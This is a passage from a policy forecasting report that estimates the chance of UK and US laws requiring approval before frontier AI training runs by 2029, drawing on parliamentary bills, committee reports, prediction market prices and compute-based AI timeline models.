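The legislative process is much shorter in Britain. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants, and the House of Lords can delay most of them by about a year but cannot block them permanently. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in July 2024. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models.

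The new government repeated the promise in its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out its plans for the parliamentary session. As Glitch's *AI* recounts, the speech included a plan to seek legislation that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". These requirements could have ranged from a reporting duty to a permit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a modest law that would make compulsory the safety commitments companies had accepted at a 2024 summit in Seoul, under which they publish their own limits on risk.

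The government never introduced the AI bill. A witness told a committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the government's public position on AI was "uncritical and deregulatory". The first parliamentary session lasted until 2026, so there was no King's Speech in 2025, and the next speech did not include an AI bill either. According to Glitch, a charity, that speech announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would direct regulators to give more weight to economic growth.

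Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and gave the minister for AI a seat at Cabinet meetings. His government's 7 September update on AI policy still listed no bill on the most powerful models.

Burnham has since become more outspoken. On 30 November he told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which systems might improve themselves without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails he wants countries to agree on:

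- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

None of the four would require a developer to get approval before training. Burnham offered them as the basis of an international agreement, not a British law. He hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could prepare British legislation.

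### The superintelligence bill

On 8 September 2026, Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced the most prominent British bill on advanced AI, which would ban artificial superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two Houses, asked Burnham to support it and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

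The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill will probably not pass in the current session, because a private member's bill rarely passes without government support and parliamentary time. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November, and it had not become law by early December.

ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The draft would prohibit any system that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower or evade the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. An individual who tried to build one, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater.

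Several parts of the draft would affect ordinary AI development:

- Nobody could pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems choose the aims or methods of AI development and no person approves them before each stage.
- The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions against improving "precursor skills", such as hacking and manipulation. Developers would have to filter their training data, for example.
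- Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and for what purpose.
- The home secretary could suspend an activity that was likely to break the law. If a system's skills came close to posing a material risk to national security, she or he could also order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

The draft bill is a ban with emergency stop orders, and it requires no application, licence or official consent. The human approval it requires for AI research comes from the developer's own staff. A developer who followed the precautions could start a training run of any size, so the bill would not count as a training permit.

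The draft could still deter large training runs more than a permit would. It presumes that a developer whose work materially improved a precursor skill took a substantial risk of creating superintelligence. General improvements in coding tend to make a model better at hacking too. Without a permit office to give it an answer in advance, a company would have to decide for itself whether a court would consider its next model reckless, and its executives could face life in prison if it guessed wrong.

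### The one British text with a training licence

ControlAI once proposed a true training permit in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written while Kyle was technology secretary. The proposal would turn the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, into a regulator. Developers would need a Training Licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. To get one, they would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including how they would shut down a dangerous system.

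Two more licences would support this one. Data centres and cloud companies with more than 10^17 FLOP per second of computing capacity would need a Compute Licence. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an Application Licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless they made the model much more capable. At the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, only about 250 chips would reach the compute threshold, although they would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

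The proposal is a campaign brief that nobody has put before Parliament as a bill. By 2026, ControlAI, which wrote the clearest British plan for training permits, had replaced the licence in its draft legislation with a ban. An older proposal, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, recommended that companies report very large training runs and perhaps, in the future, apply for a licence.

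Other parliamentary texts do not require approval before training. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* tracks a private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer. The bill would create an AI authority to coordinate existing regulators and require companies that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. Sobel also tried to add an emergency shutdown power to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His amendment, published by UK Parliament as *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would apply once an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks.

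### What parliamentary committees want

Two committees have asked the government to legislate. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), by one of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others according to risk and make developers take responsibility for harms, which they can now pass on to their customers. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. A law based on these concerns would look more like the EU's rules on high-risk uses than like a permit for training.

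According to Computer Weekly, the committee heard during its inquiry that the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator cannot approve or refuse new AI products in advance. One member compared AI to medicines, whose regulator does have that power, but the committee's main demands did not include approval before training. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

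The other report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, deals more directly with training. It lists ten gaps in British AI law, including a lack of sufficient controls on "internal pre-release deployment, training and containment". The committee also wants safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reports, and legal powers to access models and halt deployment.

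This is the first time an official British body has said the law should control training itself. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, which gives the finding some weight. But "controls" could easily mean security standards or containment rules, which a developer follows without waiting for permission. The government normally responds to such reports within two months. Its response on this point, due in January 2027, will be an early sign of whether ministers are willing to regulate anything before a model's release.

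### The government's own legislation

The government has so far preferred to add powers to a bill already in Parliament. In September 2026, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October, the government announced that it would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). A week later, it tabled an amendment.

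Smith, who opposes the amendment, writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, require developers to run tests and punish those who refuse. The power would apply to developers through their customers, so a developer could become a critical supplier under the bill if an energy company relied on its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of understanding how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

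Under either description, the power applies only if somebody is already using the model. Ministers would find it hard to use it to require a permit for training a model that has no customers yet, and British courts can strike down regulations that go beyond the Act that authorises them.

The amendment also shows the limits of what Britain can control. The business committee notes that most developers of the most capable models have their headquarters in the United States or China. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception. ControlAI's draft would cover activities if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the UK, so it might apply to a model that DeepMind's London staff designed and trained on chips in the United States. A permit law with the same reach could lead Google to move some of that work abroad. This is a good reason for ministers to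 prefer an international agreement, or rules that apply when a company offers its model in Britain.

### The calendar to the next election

Parliament dissolves automatically on 9 July 2029 if Burnham has not called an election sooner, and the election must be held by mid-August. Any bill that has not become law when Parliament dissolves is lost.

| Date | Event | Chance for a permit law |
|---|---|---|
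| January 2027 | Government's response to the business committee due | First official position on controls over training |
| 2027, probably spring or summer | Next King's Speech, if sessions last about a year | About two years to pass a bill |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester | An agreement might require new British law |
| 2028 | Probably the last King's Speech before a full-length Parliament ends | About a year for a bill to pass |
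| By mid-August 2029 | General election | Unfinished bills lapse |
| 31 December 2029 | End of the forecast period | New government would have had about four and a half months |

The Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on internet platforms, took 19 months from introduction in March 2022 to royal assent in October 2023. A permit bill that took as long would have to start by December 2027, so the 2027 King's Speech is the natural place to announce it. The Coronavirus Act 2020 passed in less than a week, and in another emergency a British government with a solid majority could pass a short permit law almost as fast, even in the autumn of 2029.

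### An estimate for the UK

The UK has perhaps a 45 per cent chance of passing a new law on the developers of the most powerful models by the end of 2029. Labour promised one, two committees have asked for legislation, and the prime minister thinks the risks are urgent. But the government has put off the bill for more than two years, and the cyber bill gives it an easier option.

The chance that such a law requires approval before training is much lower, perhaps 7 per cent. This is about half the share assumed for a binding American law, because the UK would gain less from licensing training runs that mostly happen elsewhere. Ministers and committees have also consistently asked for testing, reporting and emergency powers. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an overall chance of about 3 per cent. Inputs of 25 and 3 per cent would lower the result to about 1 per cent, while 65 and 12 per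 cent would raise it to about 8 per cent.

The UK range of 1 to 8 per cent is higher than the EU's because one determined government could pass the law without waiting for another body to propose it. The 2027 King's Speech is most likely to change this estimate. If the speech included a bill on the most powerful models, the chance of a law might rise from 45 to 80 per cent, which would raise the chance of a permit to about 6 per cent. If ministers then published a bill that included a training licence, the UK would be more likely than not to adopt the licence before 2030.

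## What prediction markets and forecasting platforms say

No open question on a major forecasting platform matches the test for adoption used here. Of the closest ones, a play-money market with 22 traders gives a 44 per cent chance of a US licence to develop frontier models by 2028. Another gives a 10 per cent chance of a formal US veto over the release of such models, but that power would not cover training. The latest available prices date from July 2026, before the Democratic victory in November.

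### Questions that have closed

Metaculus is a website whose users enter probabilities for future events and earn points for accuracy, with no money at stake. It combines their entries into a community prediction, roughly the median of recent forecasts. On 17 May 2023, the day after Sam Altman called for a licensing agency at a Senate hearing, the site opened the question *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), with a deadline at the end of 2025.

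In March 2025 the Metaculus community prediction was 10 per cent, and the middle half of the 43 forecasters gave between 5 and 15 per cent. By November the prediction had fallen to 0.1 per cent. Neither the United States nor California required a licence by the deadline.

The probability fell partly because less time remained. If a licence had been equally likely on every day, a 10 per cent chance in March would have shrunk to 1 or 2 per cent by November. The rest of the fall presumably occurred because forecasters could see that no licensing bill was close to passing in Congress or the California legislature.

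Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, copied the Metaculus question. In June 2025, its version, *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models*, stood at 21 per cent, twice the Metaculus figure from three months earlier.

Another past Manifold market was on whether the US would impose a moratorium on large training runs before 2025. Its criteria included "specific permits or approvals before conducting sufficiently large training runs" as one way to qualify. The deadline passed without a moratorium.

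Questions on whether any binding federal AI law would pass in 2025 ended with probabilities of about 1 per cent. The final forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was 1 per cent. Robinhood's contract *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* fell to 1 cent; the Take It Down Act, the 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, did not count towards it. Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* gave a 1.5 per cent chance in December 2025 of a limit on how much computing power anyone may own.

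The earlier forecasts of 10 and 21 per cent are more informative about forecasters' judgement than the 1 per cent given a few weeks before the deadline, when the outcome was easier to predict. But one "no" can't show that either earlier forecast was too high, since an event with a 10 per cent chance fails to happen nine times in ten.

### Licences, vetoes and safety checks in the United States

The open market that most closely matches a training permit is Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*, which stood at 44 per cent in April 2026. It would resolve yes if the US "creates a policy" that requires a licence to develop models above some level of capability or training budget, such as the computing power $1 billion could buy. The idea came from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

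This wording is looser than the test for adoption. The company charters in the Sanders–Casar bill might be enough for a yes even if the new department never approved a training plan. The deadline, "by 2028", could mean either the end of 2027 or the end of 2028.

In November 2025, 72 Metaculus forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that the United States government would have formal power to veto the deployment of frontier AI, the strong form of pre-deployment review, before 2028 (*Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment*, 2025). The word "formal" presumably excludes informal pressure, such as the request that led OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

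A wider Metaculus question covers any federal law, regulation or executive order that mandates safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. In August 2025 the community prediction was 35 per cent. A second question about this figure, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), resolved no. By November the prediction had dropped to 25 per cent, according to a list beside Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025).

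The question with the most forecasters, at 820 in July 2026, is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. It stood at 21 per cent that month and closes at the end of the year. According to the summary in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, one new safety requirement on private developers is enough for a yes if it depends on a model's general capability. A training permit would count, but so would a duty to report incidents.

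Forecasts on this question shifted with news about testing before release. On Manifold, one automated trader switched from no to yes in May after a report that the White House was studying a system to vet new models. Trump's order of 2 June then made the tests voluntary, and Metaculus lists the "watered down" order as a reason for a lower forecast. The question is part of a contest that Metaculus runs with the blog Astral Codex Ten, where one reader complained that their estimates ranged from 80 to 5 per cent depending on the judging criteria.

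Other questions give indirect evidence:

- In October 2025, Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave 13 per cent for restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computation before 3 January 2027.
- An emergency power to shut down large computing clusters and training runs by 2028 stood at 37 per cent on Manifold in April 2025.
- Forecasters gave 83 per cent in October 2024 to a question by will_aldred and Lawrence, in *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, which has a deadline at the end of 2029. A law against the theft of model weights would fit this question far better than a permit law.
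- A limit on computing power before 2050 had a 42 per cent chance in October 2024 on Metaculus, in a question by haukurth, in *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?*

Metaculus also tried to measure the effect of such a limit. Only 12 people took part in *US restricts compute before 2026?*, where the forecast date for AI that can develop AI software was July 2028 with the restriction and April 2027 without it.

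Metaculus forecasters don't seem to expect every frontier model released in 2029 to have been independently tested. Their forecast for *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) was 60 per cent in October 2025. It had risen to 75 per cent by June 2026, according to the list beside Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*. The question covers every country, so a single untested Chinese model could resolve it as "yes" even if the United States had a strict law.

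### Real-money contracts on AI laws before 2027

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, let people trade with real money. Both have contracts on a federal AI law in 2026 and define such a law broadly.

Under the terms of Kalshi's contract, *AILEGISLATION*, a law counts if it forbids creating products based on large language models, limits how developers train them, prevents certain uses or restricts specific exports. A training permit requirement would probably qualify as a limit on training. A law would probably also qualify if it barred chatbots from talking to customers or stopped American companies from selling models to a particular country.

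Polymarket's rules, as Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces them, cover all AI systems and include laws that require human oversight. They don't mention exports. Enacting the AI Kill Switch Act might therefore trigger a Yes payout on Polymarket but not on Kalshi, while a new export control might trigger one only on Kalshi.

Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed the Kalshi contract at 32 per cent in March 2026. In June, a $100 stake on Coinbase would have paid $400, which implies a 25 per cent chance. Trading over the previous day totalled only $8. Kalshi lets each member hold up to $25,000 in the contract, and all open positions came to about $29,000, so one trader could have dominated the market.

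Polymarket's price fell much further. Its *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* stood at 28 per cent on 14 May. Later that month, Orrery's *The market moved* recorded a one-day drop of seven points, to 23 per cent, on a listed volume of $151.51. By 3 June the price was 9 per cent, according to ClearMarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* Total volume rose only from $98,173 in mid-May to about $99,000 in June, so at most about $1,300 of trading accompanied the 19-point fall.

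For comparison, by late October traders had put $23.8 million into Polymarket's contract on control of the House, according to CoinGape's *Polymarket Prices Democrats at 92% to Flip the House as Midterms Loom*. That is about 240 times the amount in the AI contract.

### Europe and Britain

The only open forecasting question on EU regulation is about enforcement of the existing AI Act. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, which had 11 traders, put the chance of formal action against a leading AI company by the end of the year at 63 per cent. A formal request for information would count, so the forecast has almost no bearing on permits. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), resolved as yes in July 2024, with the forecast at 99 per cent.

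No platform appears to have an open question on a British AI law, so the estimates of 1 per cent for the EU and 3 per cent for the UK cannot be compared with a market price.

| Platform | Event | Deadline | Participation | Price and date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (closed) | US or California requires licences to train large models | End of 2025 | 43 forecasters, later 47 | 10%, March 2025; 0.1%, November 2025 |
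| Manifold (closed) | Same | End of 2025 | 20 traders | 21%, June 2025 |
| Manifold | US requires a licence to develop frontier models | "By 2028" | 22 traders; Ṁ663 | 39%, September 2024; 49%, February 2026; 44%, April 2026 |
| Metaculus | Formal US veto over deployment | End of 2027 | 72 forecasters | 10%, November 2025 |
| Metaculus | Federal law, regulation or order mandates safety checks | Before 20 January 2029 | Not stated | 35%, August 2025; 25%, November 2025 |
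| Manifold | Congress restricts models above a certain size or computation | Before 3 January 2027 | 20 traders | 13%, October 2025 |
| Manifold | US policy for rapid shutdown of large clusters and training runs | "By 2028" | Not stated | 37%, April 2025 |
| Metaculus | New AI safety requirement by statute or executive order | End of 2026 | 820 forecasters | 21%, July 2026 |
| Manifold | Same | End of 2026 | 34 traders; Ṁ6,900 | 26%, May 2026 |
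| Kalshi, on Solflare and Coinbase | Law restricts creation, training, use or export of language-model products | 1 January 2027 | $84,000 | 32%, March 2026; 25%, June 2026 |
| Polymarket, on ClearMarket and Struct | Law restricts creation, release, training or use, or requires human oversight | End of 2026 | 597 traders; about $99,000 | 28%, 14 May 2026; 9%, 3 June 2026 |
| Metaculus | Frontier model released in 2029 without outside evaluation | End of 2029 | 49 forecasters, later 63 | 60%, October 2025; 75%, June 2026 |
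| Metaculus | US law requires cybersecurity around AI models | Before 2030 | 44 forecasters | 83%, October 2024 |
| Metaculus | US restricts computing capacity | Before 2050 | 100 forecasters | 42%, October 2024 |
| Manifold | Formal EU enforcement action against a leading AI company | End of 2026 | 11 traders | 63%, May 2026 |

### Prices that contradict each other

Some of these prices are inconsistent with each other. The clearest case is Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, which covers laws or lasting executive orders that impose safety evaluations or licensing. In December 2025, the market's probability was 69 per cent for such a measure being in force before 2029 and 66 per cent for before 2030. The later date can't have the lower probability, because any measure in force before 2029 also counts as in force before 2030.

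A trader could have made a guaranteed profit from the mistake by buying two contracts for a total of 97. The first, bought at 66, pays 100 if a law comes before 2030. The second, bought at 31, pays 100 if no law comes before 2029. If a law comes during 2029, both contracts pay and she gets 200. Otherwise, exactly one pays and she gets 100.

Only four people had traded on the Manifold market, for a total of Ṁ121, and its prices were the same as in April. The market's probability of a law before 1 January 2026 was 34 per cent, though only weeks remained and no such law was near passage. Its probabilities for a law by the end of 2030 and for no law by then added up to 105 per cent.

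In April 2026, the licence market's page on Manifold listed two related questions with probabilities that were oddly far apart. Export controls on some generative AI software had a 22 per cent chance before 2027, while software export controls on frontier models had a 77 per cent chance by 2028. If the two questions cover roughly the same controls, these figures imply that, if none had come by the end of 2026, they would have a 70 per cent chance of coming in the following year or two.

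Metaculus does better on the questions that matter most here. It gives a deployment veto before 2028 a lower chance than mandatory safety checks before 2029, which makes sense because a government would need some kind of check to base a veto on. Still, in November 2025 the site listed two questions with the same title about Biden's old reporting duty, one at 15 per cent and the other at 5, a gap as large as the entire forecast for a veto.

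The prices of the real-money contracts also differed in early June, at 25 per cent on Kalshi and 9 per cent on Polymarket. A trader could try to profit by betting on a law at Polymarket and against one at Kalshi, but an export control could count as a yes at Kalshi and not at Polymarket, and she would lose both bets. The 25 per cent was also the price for buying a yes, and with so little trading she might have found nobody willing to take the other side of her Kalshi bet near that price.

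### Why Manifold gives 44 per cent and Metaculus 10

The questions' wording explains part of the gap. Requiring a licence to develop models is different from having the power to veto their release, and more outcomes would count as a yes under Manifold's looser criteria.

Differences in wording can explain only part of the 34-point gap between Manifold and Metaculus. Metaculus' forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that safety checks would be mandated by 20 January 2029. Almost any licensing scheme would mandate such checks, so a licence by the end of 2028 should be no more likely than that. Even on the most generous reading of Manifold's question, Metaculus' forecasters should therefore give it at most 25 per cent, which would account for 15 of the 34 points. This is approximate because the copies are dated five months apart.

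Thin trading probably explains most of the rest. Manifold's market put the licence at 50 per cent in January 2025, after about Ṁ553 of trading, and at 49 per cent thirteen months later, after about Ṁ563. People had traded only about Ṁ10 in between, although Trump had revoked Biden's order and his administration had begun to challenge state AI laws. By April 2026 the total volume was Ṁ663, less than the Ṁ1,000 that a new user gets free.

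Even the earlier movement is hard to explain as a response to news. In September 2024, Manifold put the probability of the licence at 39 per cent. The price then rose by 11 points, even though Trump, who had promised to revoke Biden's order, won the presidency during that period. One more trader and about Ṁ200 were enough to produce the rise. The probabilities for testing requirements (82 per cent) and a liability framework (39 per cent) were the same in September 2024 and April 2026.

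Play money alone seems to matter less. On the 2026 question about a safety statute or order, Manifold's 26 per cent in May was close to Metaculus' 21 per cent in July. The Manifold market had 34 traders and about ten times the volume of the licence market. A duplicate Manifold market with three traders was at 37 per cent in January. Traders on the busier market could also look up the Metaculus forecast, which may have moved the price closer to it.

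However, play money gives people little reason to correct a neglected market. If the true chance of a licence were 5 per cent, a trader could pay 56 mana to bet against it and expect 95 back, a gain of about 70 per cent in less than three years. That opportunity would probably not last if the market used dollars, but the reward for winning mana is a higher score on a website. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but an average over all its markets is weak evidence about the accuracy of one that hardly anybody trades.

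### From a price to the end of 2029

Most of the deadlines fall before the end of 2029, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from the prices to that date. Forecasters usually do this by converting a price into a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next year if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the chance over T years is P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, so h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

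The Metaculus forecast was a 10 per cent chance of a deployment veto between November 2025 and the end of 2027, a period of about 2.1 years. Assuming a constant annual chance, h = 1 − 0.9^(1/2.1), or 4.9 per cent a year. About 3.1 years remain between early December 2026 and the end of 2029, so the chance of a veto in that period is 1 − 0.951^3.1, or about 14 per cent.

| Price | Years covered | Yearly hazard rate | Chance from December 2026 to the end of 2029 |
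|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, compute restrictions before 2050: 42% | 25.2 | 2.1% | 6% |
| Metaculus, deployment veto before 2028: 10% | 2.1 | 4.9% | 14% |
| Metaculus, safety checks before 20 January 2029: 25% | 3.2 | 8.6% | 24% |
| Manifold, licence by the end of 2028: 44% | 2.7 | 19.3% | 49% |
| Manifold, licence by the end of 2027: 44% | 1.7 | 28.9% | 65% |

The 14 per cent is still the chance of a veto over release. If 15 to 20 per cent of such powers also covered the start of training, the same share assumed earlier for a major US law, the chance of a training permit would be 2 or 3 per cent. That is somewhat below the 6 per cent estimated from votes in Congress. A permit requirement could also exist without a veto over release, which would raise the chance a little.

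This result is weak evidence, mainly because the hazard rate is unlikely to be constant. Forecasters in 2025 may have thought that a Republican Congress would never override a veto, and so put the whole 10 per cent in 2027. If so, the yearly rate from now on would be about 9 per cent, and the chance by the end of 2029 would be 26 per cent instead of 14. A new president in January 2029 could also move the rate in either direction, which forecasts on a question that closes in 2027 don't cover.

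The old prices are also too low now that the election result is known, though perhaps not by much. In late October, Polymarket prices implied a 65.5 per cent chance that Democrats would win both chambers. If forecasters already thought a sweep that likely when they gave a veto a 10 per cent chance, the sweep could raise that chance to at most 10 / 0.655, or about 15 per cent, even if a veto were impossible without one. Forecasters in November 2025 may have thought a sweep less likely, which would leave room for a larger rise.

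## How compute-based timeline models treat regulation

Compute-based models forecast AI progress from the growth of computing power, and most have no input for government limits on training. One model lets users add a cap on training runs, and one forecaster explicitly adds a delay of 3 to 10 years for regulation. Other forecasts include regulation only as a caveat or leave it out, so their dates are in effect conditional on governments not limiting training. In a simple example, a worldwide cap at 10^26 FLOP delays AI by 2 to 28 years, depending mainly on how fast algorithms improve.

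### When the largest run becomes big enough

A compute-based forecast starts with an estimate of how much computation it would take to train an AI with a given capability, such as doing the work of an AI researcher. The forecaster then projects the size of the largest training run in each coming year. The forecast date is the first year in which the largest run uses at least the estimated amount of computation.

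The size of the biggest run depends on how much a developer spends and how much computation a dollar buys. Algorithms matter too, because better ones let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Forecasters therefore multiply the physical FLOP by a measure of algorithmic efficiency and call the result effective compute:

E(t) = S(t) × H(t) × A(t)

Here S is spending on the largest run at time t, H is FLOP per dollar, and A is algorithmic efficiency compared with the starting year. The capability arrives when E reaches the requirement R, measured in FLOP with the starting year's algorithms. If E grows by the same factor g every year, the wait in years is:

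t* = ln(R / E(0)) / ln(g)

Suppose the world's largest run at the start of 2027 is the size of Larch's, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and costs $300 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Spending triples every year, FLOP per dollar rises by a third and efficiency triples, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 4/3 × 3 = 12 each year. If the capability requires 10^30 effective FLOP, about 3,333 times the size of the 2027 run, the wait is ln(3,333) / ln(12), or 3.3 years, and the AI arrives in April 2030.

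The growth rates are close to published estimates, but the requirement is invented. Real models use a range of possible requirements, which is a large part of why they forecast a range of dates instead of a single one. At a growth rate of 12 times a year, a requirement ten times higher would delay the AI by only 11 months.

### Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated the required computation by comparison with biology. Its anchors include the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and the computation involved in evolving that brain. Cotra spread her probability across these anchors but, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, assigned 10 per cent to the possibility that all of them were far too low. Her other inputs were spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress.

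The report's median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom but argues that a date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Most of the current forecasts it considers fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Cotra's core calculation has no separate input for regulation. A user who expected a permit law would have to represent it as lower spending. In a comment on her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader pointed out that people would probably try to regulate AI, which could delay it.

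Tom Davidson's 2023 report, published by Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Like Cotra, he starts from an effective compute requirement, but he adds a feedback loop. According to his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, better AI automates more tasks, which attracts more investment and speeds up hardware research, and these lead to better AI. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

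Davidson's model has no separate input for regulation. Its milestones depend on what AI could readily do, so a law that kept AI out of courtrooms would affect them only indirectly, by reducing revenue and then investment. A training permit requirement would affect them more directly, because it could stop developers from using investment to train a larger model.

### GATE and the limits to scaling

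*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, builds a compute calculation into a model of the economy. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. The resulting effective compute determines which work tasks AI can do, and the extra economic output funds more investment. Users set inputs such as the compute needed for full automation and the cost of expanding chip production quickly, and the model projects automation, investment and economic growth over time.

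Among the models compared here, only GATE comes with a suggested way to simulate a limit on training. Users can apply "artificial 'caps' on large training runs to mimic regulatory constraints", or tax hardware purchases. They choose the cap themselves, so it isn't an estimate of how likely or how strict a real one would be. Epoch AI also says that the model leaves out rules against automating certain occupations, such as lawyer and judge.

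GATE may understate the disruption from a sudden law because, in its standard version, a single planner with perfect foresight makes every investment decision. This planner could move money from larger training runs to better algorithms years before a cap took effect. A real developer might learn the details of a permit law only after ordering its chips.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, 2024) also examined whether electric power, chip manufacturing, data and delays in moving information between chips would limit the largest training runs. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 2,000 times the 10^26 threshold, would probably be feasible by 2030. The study was about technical feasibility, so its four constraints don't include legal limits.

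Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that computing power, investment and energy use will keep growing exponentially until 2030, but lists "tight regulation" among the most credible reasons they might not. Other possible reasons are a change in investor sentiment, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

Growth could also slow without a law. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run in the example grew at that rate instead of fourfold a year, the AI would arrive nine months later, in January 2031.

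### Models of AI-assisted research

The newest models concentrate on how much AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in training compute or human staff. Their condition is a product of three elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

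(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results, and estimate that the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability is about 6.5. The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

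The current figure is probably lower. Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is a gain of only about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' report is very likely an overestimate. But they think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

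These equations have no term for regulation, but Cunningham and colleagues raise it several times in the text. They note that regulation could keep humans in research jobs after AI becomes able to replace them, and that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment. They write that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration "in its tracks", citing at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in early 2026 after local opposition. They also argue that if progress still depends on more compute, even small obstacles to releasing models would reduce the revenue that pays for that compute. A pre-deployment review could therefore slow later training runs. They don't estimate the size of any of these effects.

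METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does give a date. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In this model, developed by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year. As effective compute rises, AI does a growing share of AI research.

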